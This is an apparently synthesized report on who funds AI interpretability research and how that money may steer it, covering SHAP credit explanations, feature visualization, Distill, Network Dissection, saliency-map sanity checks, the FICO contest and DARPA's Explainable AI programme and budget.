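# Who Pays for Interpretability Research: Company and State Funding and the Questions It Favours

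## What interpretability research is and how money can steer it

Interpretability is research into how a trained AI model reaches its outputs. Engineers choose a neural network's design and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Interpretability research is needed because nobody can tell by reading the weights why a model gave one answer rather than another. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that developers control how a model learns but not what it learns.

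Two of the field's branches matter most here. Explainable AI (XAI), the name most state programmes use, aims to give a model's users understandable reasons for its decisions. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the internal parts and computations that cause a model's behaviour. Universities and company labs do both kinds of work, with money from companies, government agencies and foundations. A ministry that wants doctors to trust a diagnostic tool and a company that wants to know whether its chatbot deceives people may both fund "interpretability" and get very different research.

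### One refused loan, three explanations

*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a bank's model refuses a loan to Ann, a 30-year-old applicant. In the United States, the bank would have to justify the refusal under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, both cited in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025).

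One way to produce reasons is with an attribution method, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. For a photograph, researchers often draw the scores as a heat map called a saliency map. For Ann, they make a ranked list of age, education, income and so on. Such a list is a post hoc explanation, meaning one made after training without changing the model.

SHAP, the most widely used method of this kind for tables of data, uses a formula from game theory called the Shapley value. It considers every order in which Ann's details could be added, calculates how much each detail changes the expected score when it is added, and averages those changes for each detail. In an invented example, the average applicant scores 0.6. Given only Ann's age, the expected score is 0.4; given only her education, it is 0.5; given both, it is 0.2, which means refusal. Age changes the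 score by −0.2 if added first and by −0.3 if added after education, so its value is −0.25. The same calculation gives education a value of −0.15. The two values add up to −0.4, the difference between Ann's score and the average.

A lender can turn scores into a letter by grouping related details into factors, comparing the applicant with an approved reference profile, and printing the few factors with the largest contributions as the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs this procedure and asks what would justify treating the largest contributions as the true reasons. The question is fair because the scores are easy to change. Hwang and colleagues imagine a lender who fears a lawsuit over age and regroups ages into "below 50" and "50 and above" before running SHAP. Ann's age then no longer looks unusual and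 drops down the list. They also did something similar with real survey data on income. For one person, sorting ages into twelve bands moved age from the most important feature to the fifth, even though the model and the SHAP software were unchanged.

The bank could instead use a model simple enough to read. FICO, the company behind the main American credit score, ran a contest on applications for home equity credit. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021) describes IBM's first-place entry, a model consisting of two rules with three conditions each. It predicted repayment with 72% accuracy, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), which used the same data, reports evidence that a carefully designed readable model may lose no accuracy. With a model like this, Ann needs no separate explanation,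 since anyone can check which condition she failed.

Neither approach helps much with a large language model, which has far too many weights to read and does internal computation that a list of scores leaves out. A researcher can instead look for the part of the model that drives the decision and run an intervention test, which means changing the model's internals and checking whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) did this for mortgage decisions in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. Both work at the Bank of England, but the views in the paper are their own. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's name, with one name associated with Black Americans and the other with White Americans, and ran them through Gemma-3-12B, a language model whose weights Google publishes. The approval rates were almost the same,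 at 27.13% and 27.27%.

The pairs did differ inside the model. Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the model's internal activity for one name in each pair from its activity for the other, then averaged the differences. The average difference grew through nearly all of the model's 48 layers and almost vanished in the last. They then ran the model on 32 approved applications with White-associated names and added this difference, multiplied by up to 40, to its internal activity. Adding the difference at 40 times its size in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. As a control, they added the difference between two names from the same group, and this had much less effect.

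That is good evidence that the model carries information about race that can change its decisions, but not that it refuses real applicants because of race. The approval rates were level, and no real application would produce a push forty times the normal size. The results also varied between models. In Qwen2.5 the asymmetry went in the opposite direction, and Llama-3.1 gave no reliable reversals. The two researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to split a model's internal activity into many separate features with few active at once, but found no feature that represented race. Barez and colleagues warn that showing that an intervention changes behaviour is a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it.

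### Is it a picture, is it inside the model, is it tested, is it about safety?

Labels are a poor guide to what a piece of research does. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) count four uses of the word "mechanistic", from a strict one that requires causal claims to a loose one that covers the entire field. The charge that funders prefer attractive pictures to work that makes AI safer adds to the confusion by treating several separate properties as one.

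Saliency maps and feature visualizations are both pictures, but a saliency map concerns the input, while a feature visualization concerns the model's internals. To make a feature visualization, the researcher generates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit, to show what the unit responds to. Either kind of picture can be a mere visual demonstration, which here means a picture or interactive display offered as evidence of understanding without any test that could show it wrong.

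A picture can also be the result of a test. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a network that generates scenes of churches. They found units that were active where trees appeared and switched off 20 of them. More than half the tree pixels disappeared from the images, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. If the trees had stayed, the images would have visibly contradicted the claim that these units help produce trees.

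People also mean different things by "tested". FICO had data scientists guess the model's output from explanations, and it based 70% of each entry's score on the accuracy of the guesses and 30% on the time taken. That measures whether an explanation is useful to a person, while the intervention tests on Gemma and the church network measure whether it is true of the model. A vivid but wrong explanation might do well on a looser user test, such as one that asked only whether people felt satisfied. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, which counts an explanation as mechanistic only if it yields predictions that could turn out false.

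This report calls work safety-relevant if it aims to detect, predict or correct harmful model behaviour and includes a test on such behaviour. Plenty of careful mechanistic research does neither. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) traces how language models add two numbers by placing them on a helix, a spiral with several periods. Removing the helix from a layer's activity hurt the model's addition about as much as removing the whole layer. The finding is well tested, but addition is a harmless skill. Barez and colleagues count scientific curiosity as a good reason to do such work, and they call the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested".

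| Work | A picture? | About the model's internals? | Tested? | Safety-relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score list for Ann (Hwang and colleagues) | Often, as a bar chart | No | Not by itself | Only if someone uses it to look for discrimination and checks the result |
| Two-rule credit model (Arya and colleagues) | No | Yes, the rules are the whole model | Yes, on people | No |
| Names in mortgage decisions (Tripathy and Buckmann) | No | Yes | Yes, by intervention | Yes |
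| Tree units (Bau and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes, by intervention | No |
| Addition on a helix (*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*) | No | Yes | Yes, by intervention | No |

### What a funder can change

A funder rarely tells a professor what to conclude. It has quieter means, and each leaves its own paper trail.

- The wording of a call for proposals, the published text that sets out what research a funder will pay for and on what terms. A call for "explanations users can trust" invites different applicants from a call for "causal analysis of model internals". The record is the call itself, set beside the abstracts of the awards that followed. The policy group behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* worked from such abstracts, sorting a random 100 American awards per year by hand. It notes that the method misses any aim that appears only in the full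 application, and that many of the sorting decisions were judgement calls.
- Deliverables, the things a grantee must hand over, such as a prototype, a software package, a paper or a patent. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the best-known explainable AI programme. Contracts, programme documents and final reports list what was due.
- The measure of success. FICO's formula rewarded explanations that people could use quickly, and a two-rule model suits that very well. Evaluation plans and scoring rules are the record here, when they exist in public. Arya and colleagues knew FICO's weights only from a presentation, and FICO never disclosed the scores.
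- The length and size of a grant, which award databases list. *Is Research Funding Always Beneficial?* (2022) notes that a large grant may redirect the programme of a whole research group.
- Compute and model access. Access means what a researcher can do with a model: only send it queries, or also read and change its internals. An intervention test needs the fuller kind, which companies often withhold. Tripathy and Buckmann chose Gemma partly because its weights are open, used sparse autoencoders that came with it, and had a compute grant from BlueDot Impact, given for AI safety research. Methods sections and acknowledgements record all this.
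- Jobs for graduates. A student who hopes to join a company lab has a reason to learn that lab's methods years before it pays anything. Author affiliations and career histories give some evidence. One author of the survey by Barez and colleagues, for instance, lists both MIT and the AI company Anthropic. An affiliation proves a tie and leaves open whether the tie changed anyone's topic.

Governments also have less precise tools. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes prizes, advance purchase commitments, and a preference for interpretable systems in federal purchasing.

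### Did the money change the work, or find it?

Suppose an agency asks for heat maps and gets a hundred papers with them. The money may have changed what people studied, or researchers who already made heat maps may have seen the call and applied. The list of awards would look the same either way.

The best evidence on how money steers research comes from other sciences. It suggests that much of the effect of targeted funding comes from attracting scientists who already work on similar topics. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded to targeted calls from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Getting a scientist to move even to a slightly different topic took a substantial amount of money. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that similarity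 to a call affected whether scientists applied far more than the amount of money on offer did. Being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) removed the effect of who applies by offering American professors hypothetical grants of random size and length and asking how each would change their research. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Realistic changes of 15 to 30% in the grants moved the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points. Myers and Tham conclude that grant design affects who applies more than what winners then do. However, the professors were not responding to real money, and the experiment varied only size and length. Other conditions, such as a required prototype or a fixed scoring rule, might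 have a larger effect.

Even when a programme changes what it funds, the change may fade before publication. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared project descriptions from European and American health programmes with the resulting papers, and found a clearer shift in the descriptions than in the papers. Applicants know how to tailor proposals to a funding call, so a count of award abstracts can overstate a funder's influence on the science.

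Surveys have the same problem separating cause from effect. *Research grants, sources of ideas and the effects on academic research* (Hottenrott and Lawson, 2014) found that large firms were more likely to influence the agenda of German university research units that got a larger share of their budget from industry. The firms may have changed what these units studied, or they may have chosen units that already liked industrial problems.

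Money's influence on research is easier to isolate when outside events suddenly change funding conditions. In early 2025 news spread that American agencies were screening grants for a list of flagged words. *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026) compared economists at universities that depend heavily on federal money with those at universities that depend on it less. The share of papers using flagged words about gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points more at the heavily dependent universities, and the result was similar without the papers that acknowledged federal funding. So money can influence work it doesn't pay for, and a search of acknowledgements would miss that influence. However, when Rohner and colleagues classified authors only by their own university, the effect shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant.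 The study also concerns a threat to take money away, which may work differently from an offer of money.

When a paper has several funders, it is also hard to tell which of them influenced it. Hwang and colleagues, in a paper about SHAP, thank a partnership between New York University and the Korean university KAIST, two South Korean state funders and the US National Science Foundation. The acknowledgement doesn't show which of them, if any, shaped the research question. Public records can provide stronger evidence that funding steered research when a call for proposals came before the work, the results reflect the call's specific demands, and the grantees had not already been doing that kind of research. Checking the last condition means reading what they published before the money arrived.

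## Company labs and the first pictures of neural networks, 2015 to 2020

Interpretability researchers developed many of their early methods on image classifiers, networks that take a photograph and return a label such as "banana" or "red fox". A classifier has layers of many units, and each unit responds more strongly to some patches of an image than to others. From 2015, employees of Google and later OpenAI made some of the best-known pictures of what those units respond to, and released their tools for free. University groups studied the same kinds of network with both public and company money.

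### DeepDream and feature visualization

In June 2015 three Google software engineers, one of them an intern, used an image classifier to generate pictures. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) describes how they started with random noise and kept altering it to make it more like what the network classified as a banana. This worked only if they also made neighbouring pixels vary together, as they do in photographs. The pictures of dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The engineers guessed that the training photographs had never included a dumbbell on its own, but they reported no test of this.

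They also started with an ordinary photograph, chose a layer and amplified whatever it responded to. Clouds turned into birds, and towers and pagodas appeared along horizons. Two weeks later they released the code in *DeepDream* (2015), noting that the process had also generated "some beautiful art".

Google did not invent the technique, which is called activation maximization. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, trace the core idea to a 2009 report from the University of Montreal. It goes like this:

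1. Choose a unit in a trained network and keep all the network's weights fixed.
2. Feed in an image of random noise, x, and record the unit's activation, a(x), the number that measures how strongly it responds.
3. Calculate, for every pixel, how much a tiny change would raise the activation. This set of numbers is the gradient, ∂a/∂x.
4. Move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, so that the new image is x + η ∂a/∂x, where η is a small step size.
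5. Repeat. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took 2,560 steps for most of their images.

On its own, this method produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that excite the unit strongly but look like static to a person. To remove them, the three researchers shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that survived these changes could build up. They also rewrote the image as a sum of waves with separated colours, which made large shapes easier to form than static. Other groups used a second network that had learned to make realistic images. This gives the most photographic results, but nobody can be sure which parts come from the classifier and which from the second network.

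Feature visualizations are legible partly because of what the researcher adds, and a legible picture can still mislead. For one unit, the method produced an image resembling the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When the researchers asked for several images different from each other, some had no eyes, but all had fur. Photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this pattern, and one showed a spoon with a texture like dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert concluded that single units may be the wrong pieces to study, and that feature visualization alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding.

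### Distill, a journal for interactive pictures

*Feature Visualization* appeared in Distill, an online journal for clear and often interactive articles about machine learning. Carter and Olah (2017) announced the journal on Google's research blog, in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research. They argued that ordinary journals could not print interactive diagrams, so people who made them got no academic credit. With Distill, company researchers were therefore openly trying to change what earned academic credit.

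According to Distill, the journal's prize had an endowment of $125,000 from Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, DeepMind and the Open Philanthropy Project. Individual prizes were to be $10,000. Open Philanthropy gave $25,000, which Good Ventures' *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* (2017) lists under its work on risks from advanced AI. So a funder concerned with AI risk paid for clear exposition, but the sum was small and the prize covered machine learning in general.

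*Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018), a critical post on the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, counted 26 authors across Distill's first ten pieces, 21 of them at Google. Twelve of the 26 were also editors. These seem to be bylines rather than people, since the twelve include six for Olah, five for Shan Carter and one for Arvind Satyanarayan. Google also owned Distill's web domain, although Carter and Olah had called Distill an independent organisation.

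Distill (2018) acknowledged the conflicts of interest and described bringing in independent acting editors to deal with them. Their independence varied. Ian Goodfellow, who handled the review of *Feature Visualization*, worked at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, as did Olah. Phillip Isola of MIT handled the review of a later article by Google and OpenAI staff. But Distill published its reviews, which few journals did, so outsiders could at least read the objections.

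Distill's editors were worn out and stopped taking submissions in July 2021. They were volunteers with other jobs and had sometimes spent more than 50 hours improving a single article. They had also decided they were wrong to think that a journal's name would get work taken seriously. In their experience, open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones ignored it even when a journal had published it (Distill, 2021). Their main obstacle had been the effort and the rare mix of scientific and design skill that each article took. The editors had every reason to claim influence, so their admission counts against the idea that Distill changed academic incentives very much.

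### Scoring units against labels at MIT

Someone still has to interpret a picture of what excites a unit. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) at MIT tried to replace that judgement with a score. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked which pixels belonged to a lamp, a cat's leg, a striped texture and so on. They then scored every unit as a detector for each of these things.

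For one unit, they ran every Broden image through the network and recorded where the unit was active, and how strongly. They set a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceeded. They enlarged the unit's coarse activation map to the size of the image, kept the regions above the threshold, and compared those with the regions people had marked for each concept. The score is called intersection over union:

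score = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in either region

Both totals cover all the relevant images. A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit is labelled with the highest-scoring one.

That threshold is low. If a unit's active regions and the marked lamps each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough to make the unit a "lamp detector", because 77 ÷ 1,923 is just over 0.04. The MIT group reported that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable. They also asked people to check the labels. In the last of five layers of one network, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer they accepted only 37%, partly because Broden had too few words for simple colours and textures. The method gives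 a unit no credit for responding to something Broden doesn't contain.

Bau and colleagues tested whether single units mean anything in particular. They rotated a layer's activity, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones, and adjusted the next layer to undo the rotation. The network classified images exactly as before, but the number of distinct concepts that had a unit detecting them fell by 80%. So the readability of a network's units can vary a great deal with no change in accuracy.

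In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) tested whether units in image-generating networks cause objects to appear, which the earlier work had not shown. They forced a set of units on, then off, and measured the difference in how much of an object appeared. They used this method to remove trees from generated pictures of churches. In generated conference rooms, switching off 20 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows, while tables and chairs shrank but did not disappear. Switching on door units could add a door to a building, but not to the sky or a tree.

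They also found a practical use. Someone picked out, in about ten minutes, 20 units that were active where images looked broken. Switching them off cut a standard measure of the gap between generated and real images from 43.16 to 27.14, whereas switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. The work includes an interactive demonstration and many attractive pictures, and the pictures show the results of tests that could have failed.

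### Atlases, and a test with noodles

In 2019, Google and OpenAI researchers introduced activation atlases, described in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019). They recorded the activity of a whole layer at one random spot in each of one million images. They arranged these records on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into a grid, averaged the activity in each square, and made a feature visualization of each average. The result is a large sheet of tiny pictures, with fur in one region and buildings in another.

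Carter and his colleagues noticed something like a baseball in the map for "great white shark" and suspected that the network confused a baseball's red stitching with a shark's open mouth. When they pasted part of a baseball onto a photograph that the network had labelled "grey whale", the label changed to "great white shark". In OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*, the map suggested that the network used noodles to tell woks from frying pans, and adding noodles to the corner of a picture fooled it 45% of the time. Some other attacks that people designed this way worked up to 93% of the time.

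Here the researchers used a picture to make a prediction, then tested it. OpenAI presented the work as safety research, arguing that people need to audit networks before using them where mistakes are serious. Misidentifying a wok is harmless, so the test was only practice for such an audit. OpenAI compared the noodle mistake to problems of bias and fairness, where a model also relies on something that merely tends to accompany the right answer, but it tested no such case. The announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for a job at OpenAI, which directly linked this style of research to a career.

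In 2020 OpenAI released *Microscope*, a website of ready-made feature visualizations for every significant layer and unit of eight image networks. Each unit has its own link, so if a researcher says that one unit detects cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector, anyone can look up all three in seconds. OpenAI hoped the site would support its circuits project, which began a line of work on how units connect.

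### Who paid, and why images?

| Work | Who paid | What academics could reuse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDream (2015) | Google, as employer | Code, and images under an open licence (some also needed MIT's permission, because they came from a network MIT had trained) |
| Feature visualization (2017) | Google, as employer | Lucid, a software library; text and diagrams under an open licence |
| Network Dissection (2017) | US National Science Foundation, US Navy, an MIT initiative, Toyota, Google, Amazon, Facebook and NVIDIA | Code and the labelled images |
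| GAN Dissection (2018) | MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, DARPA, National Science Foundation and NVIDIA | Code, data and interactive demonstrations |
| Activation Atlases (2019) | Google and OpenAI, as employers | Notebooks that run in a browser |
| Microscope (2020) | OpenAI, as employer | Ready-made images for eight networks |

Companies funded the projects in the table through salaries rather than grants, so they issued no calls for proposals asking professors to make pictures. But universities could use the companies' free tools. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) introduced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* with notebooks that reproduced their images at the click of a button, with no software to install. Such tools make one kind of research easier than the alternatives, and some researchers probably chose topics partly for that reason. The record of these projects doesn't show how many did.

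Researchers also had good reasons to study images that had little to do with funders' tastes. Image networks were free to download with all their weights, so researchers could do more than send them queries. The networks were small enough that, as OpenAI pointed out, interpretability needed comparatively little computing power, though drawing every unit in one could still take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor. Universities had already collected the photographs with labelled pixels that Network Dissection depended on. Anyone can also recognise a wheel in a picture, while a unit in a network that handles tables of loan data might be just as important but correspond to nothing people can see.

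The MIT group's history also suggests that funders mostly supported this work rather than started it. Some of the group's members had reported object detectors inside a scene classifier by 2015. The original *Network Dissection* paper does not list DARPA among its funders, but the longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), acknowledges DARPA's explainable AI programme. So DARPA was backing people who already did this work. The National Science Foundation did fund pictures explicitly. The GAN Dissection paper records that one of the foundation's grants to the group was for "Advancing Visual Recognition with Feature Visualizations". Yet the group used its funding to build a scoring system and an intervention test.

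### A Google team tests the heat maps

Saliency maps, the heat maps that mark which pixels mattered to a classification, had spread even though nobody knew what a correct one looked like. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) complained that researchers were often guided by how good the maps looked. This was the best-known attack on attractive but uninformative pictures, and it came from inside Google, which was producing a lot of pictures itself. Five of the six authors, including Ian Goodfellow, gave Google email addresses, and the sixth, Julius Adebayo, did the work during a Google residency.

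They reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, the map should change when that learning is removed. They checked this in two ways.

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting with the layer nearest the output. At each stage they redrew the saliency map and compared it with the original. They also tried randomizing a single layer at a time while the others kept their trained weights. In the largest network, Inception v3, randomizing all the layers took 17 stages and erased everything the network had learned.

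In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be marked "shirt", and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. To show why this matters, they gave the example of diagnoses assigned to CT scans at random. If the explanations stayed the same, they could not have been about the link between scan and diagnosis.

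The simplest method, the gradient, shows how much a small change to each pixel would alter the network's score for a label. It passed, and so did GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from one of the network's last layers. Guided Backpropagation calculates the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner images. It failed because its maps stayed almost the same however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM's map by Guided Backpropagation's, also failed.

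Two other methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, produced maps in which a bird was still visible after several stages of scrambling, so a person would probably have accepted them. But the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the scrambling began. These methods multiply the gradient by the image or do something close to it, so the bird's outline appears regardless of what the network has learned.

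Adebayo and colleagues illustrated the point with an edge detector, an old type of image software that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network. Its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had biased the earlier test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A trained network will respond to it and an untrained one may too, so their maps can look alike even if the method works perfectly. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the right answer depended on only part of the picture. In one, a network saw two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and had to name the one from a certain group. Guided Backpropagation now passed the test, highlighting only the espresso for the trained network and both objects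 for an untrained one.

This is a fair objection to the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the model. It is less reassuring for anyone who uses the method on ordinary photographs, where the map may still look the same for a trained network and a useless one. Yona and Greenfeld agree that a method which really ignores the model is no good for explaining it. They worry more that the tests are too easy to pass, so passing is weak evidence that a map is right. Researchers still use these tests. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight-scrambling test to a newer kind of image network and takes the low similarity between maps as a sign that they reflect what the model responds to.

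### FICO asks for an explanation of a black box

FICO posed its question publicly through a credit contest it ran in 2018 with Google and academics from several universities. Entrants received data on about 10,000 anonymous applications and had to predict whether each borrower would fall seriously behind on payments. Rudin and Radin (2019), in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, recall that the task was to build a black box, a model too complicated to understand, and then explain it.

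Cynthia Rudin's team at Duke University declined to do that. They had found that complicated and simple models differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy on this data, so they submitted a model that anyone could follow. It sorts the facts about an applicant into ten groups, such as late payments or recent credit inquiries, gives each group a risk score, and combines the scores into one overall risk. They added a website where people could change an applicant's details and see the result. Rudin and Radin write that they expected this approach to lose them the prize.

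IBM's two-rule model won first place in FICO's contest, and FICO gave the Duke team a separate recognition award for its transparency. Both models were readable, so the outcome doesn't fit the idea that the company wanted opacity. Although the contest's framing favoured black boxes, its scoring favoured models that people could use.

Rudin made the broader case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong in places, because nobody would need the model if the explanation matched it everywhere. She also argues that companies have a financial motive to prefer black boxes, because they can charge for predictions from a secret model but hardly for a rule that fits on an index card. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.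 She reports that three short rules about age, sex and past offences predict this about as well.

That is a plausible motive for firms that sell predictions. It explains much less about the image work, because Google and OpenAI studied networks that anyone could download. Showing that companies paid academics to study explanations in order to protect black boxes would also require evidence about particular grants.

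The usual reply to Rudin is that post hoc methods are needed where no readable model performs as well. Her best cases involve tables with a few dozen meaningful columns, while a small colour photograph contains about 150,000 numbers, none of which means anything alone, and no short list of rules about them will recognise a bird. Rudin doesn't find this decisive. Her group built an image network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, and reported accuracy on bird species close to that of ordinary networks. But nobody has a readable substitute for a large language model with similar ability. And an auditor examining a company's existing model has to work with that model, even if somebody could have built a simpler one.

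## United States federal money: DARPA and the National Science Foundation, 2016 to 2023

In August 2016, two years before FICO's contest, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, called for proposals from universities and companies to make AI systems explain themselves. It offered far more money than FICO did, and its Explainable AI programme ran from May 2017 to 2021. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of American university computer science, had no similar programme. It paid for interpretability mostly through ordinary grants scattered among its other AI awards, so outsiders have had to estimate how much it spent.

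### What DARPA asked for

DARPA's call *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) was about the "end user", someone who depends on an AI system's decisions and needs to know the reasons for them. Its two examples were people who don't build or study AI models: an intelligence analyst whose software recommends activity for further investigation, and a test operator who has to decide how to use a new autonomous system on future missions.

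DARPA had three concerns:

- Explainable models. Applicants could modify a neural network so that it learned features people recognise, use a model simple enough to read, or treat an existing model as a black box and fit a simpler one to its behaviour.
- Explanation interfaces. These cover whatever the user sees and does, including pictures, sentences and a dialogue in which the user can ask for more detail.
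- The psychology of explanation. A separate team would summarise what psychologists knew about explanations, then build a computer model to predict how well a given explanation would work.

DARPA assumed that the most accurate models tend to be the hardest to explain. At a briefing for applicants, programme manager David Gunning showed a graph with decision trees at the explainable end and deep learning at the accurate end. His slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), label the explainability scale "notional", so the graph was a sketch rather than a plot of measurements. FICO's contest later produced a case where the trade-off nearly vanished, but it used a table of loan data. DARPA mostly had video, images and simulated vehicles in mind, and the assumption was more reasonable for those.

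The call also allowed explanations with little connection to how a model works. DARPA suggested training a second network to write explanations without identifying the features the original network used. It also suggested using story generation to "rationalize" a system's reasoning plausibly. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a later set of slides (Gunning, 2017), includes an example in which the explanation for labelling a bird a downy woodpecker is that it is black and white with a red spot on its crown. This describes the bird well but may not be why the network chose the label.

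Applicants had to pick at least one of two problem areas. In data analysis, a model classifies events in video, images and text, and the analyst has to discard its false alarms. In autonomy, a simulated vehicle or other agent learns by trial and error, and the operator decides which missions to trust it with. DARPA planned 18 months of demonstrations on problems the teams chose, then 30 months of comparisons on shared problems. The Naval Research Laboratory would run the evaluation.

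DARPA's call for proposals ruled out grants and offered contracts and similar agreements instead, although universities announced their awards as grants. These agreements came with a lot of supervision. Every team had to send the agency a technical report and a spending report each month, slides after every review, all its software with the source code, and a final report. DARPA would visit at least once a year. Teams had to supply links to any papers they wrote, but the minimum deliverables did not include papers.

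Each developer team also had to deliver a prototype with both a model and a user interface. A team that spent four years tracing a mechanism inside a network but built nothing for an analyst to use would not have met the terms.

### Who got the contracts

DARPA chose eleven developer teams, which Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe one by one.

| Lead | Problem area | What the team worked on |
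|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Both | Extra networks that explain a first one, and networks built from readable modules |
| Charles River Analytics | Both | Experiments on a trained model to work out what causes its outputs, presented as a story |
| University of California, Los Angeles | Both | Diagrams that break a scene into its parts, causes and aims |
| Oregon State University | Autonomy | Tools for finding flaws in agents that play strategy games |
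| Palo Alto Research Center | Autonomy | A simulated drone that shares a vocabulary with its operator |
| Carnegie Mellon University | Autonomy | Readable decision rules, and tracing an agent's choices to its training data |
| SRI International | Data analysis | Answers to questions about images, with the visual evidence marked |
| Raytheon BBN | Data analysis | Answers to questions about images, using labelled units and heat maps |
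| University of Texas at Dallas | Data analysis | Models built from logic and probability that a user can correct |
| Texas A&M University | Data analysis | Simple models that imitate a complicated one, with heat maps |
| Rutgers University | Data analysis | Choosing the training examples that best explain a decision |

Universities led seven of these teams, and the other four had university partners. The psychology team came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, with researchers from Michigan Technological University and the firm MacroCognition.

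Many of the winners were already working on explanation. In its call, DARPA cited earlier research as examples of promising directions, and researchers who had done that work were on at least four of the eleven winning teams. Trevor Darrell and Zeynep Akata, whose work on generated explanations DARPA cited, were on Berkeley's team. Margaret Burnett and Weng-Keen Wong, who joined Oregon State's team, had helped build an explanation interface for a simple text classifier, and DARPA presented that interface as a model to improve on. David Jensen joined the Charles River team, and Song-Chun Zhu led the UCLA team.

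DARPA and the researchers it funded influenced each other. According to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), the agency's own retrospective, DARPA spent a year surveying researchers and analysing possible strategies before it issued the call. It is hard to credit DARPA with inventing the research directions it paid for, since it had learned about some of them from people it later funded.

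By November 2017, six months after work began, Gunning was presenting Network Dissection, MIT's method for labelling units, as part of the programme. The MIT researcher Antonio Torralba was on Raytheon BBN's team, which planned to turn the labels into sentences, such as one explaining that an object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars. The MIT group was interested in such units before it received DARPA's money, but using them in an explanation for an analyst was closer to what DARPA's call had asked for.

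### What the programme cost

The figures in DARPA's budget documents add up to about $73.4 million for the programme over fiscal years 2017 to 2020, including the amount requested for 2020. DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (February 2018) lists $11.1 million for 2017. The next year's edition, DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2019), lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020.

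The true total could be higher, because the programme continued into fiscal 2021, or lower, because the 2020 figure was only a request. DARPA requested $22.0 million for 2019 but a year later reported the figure as $18.8 million. The total was probably at least $70 million.

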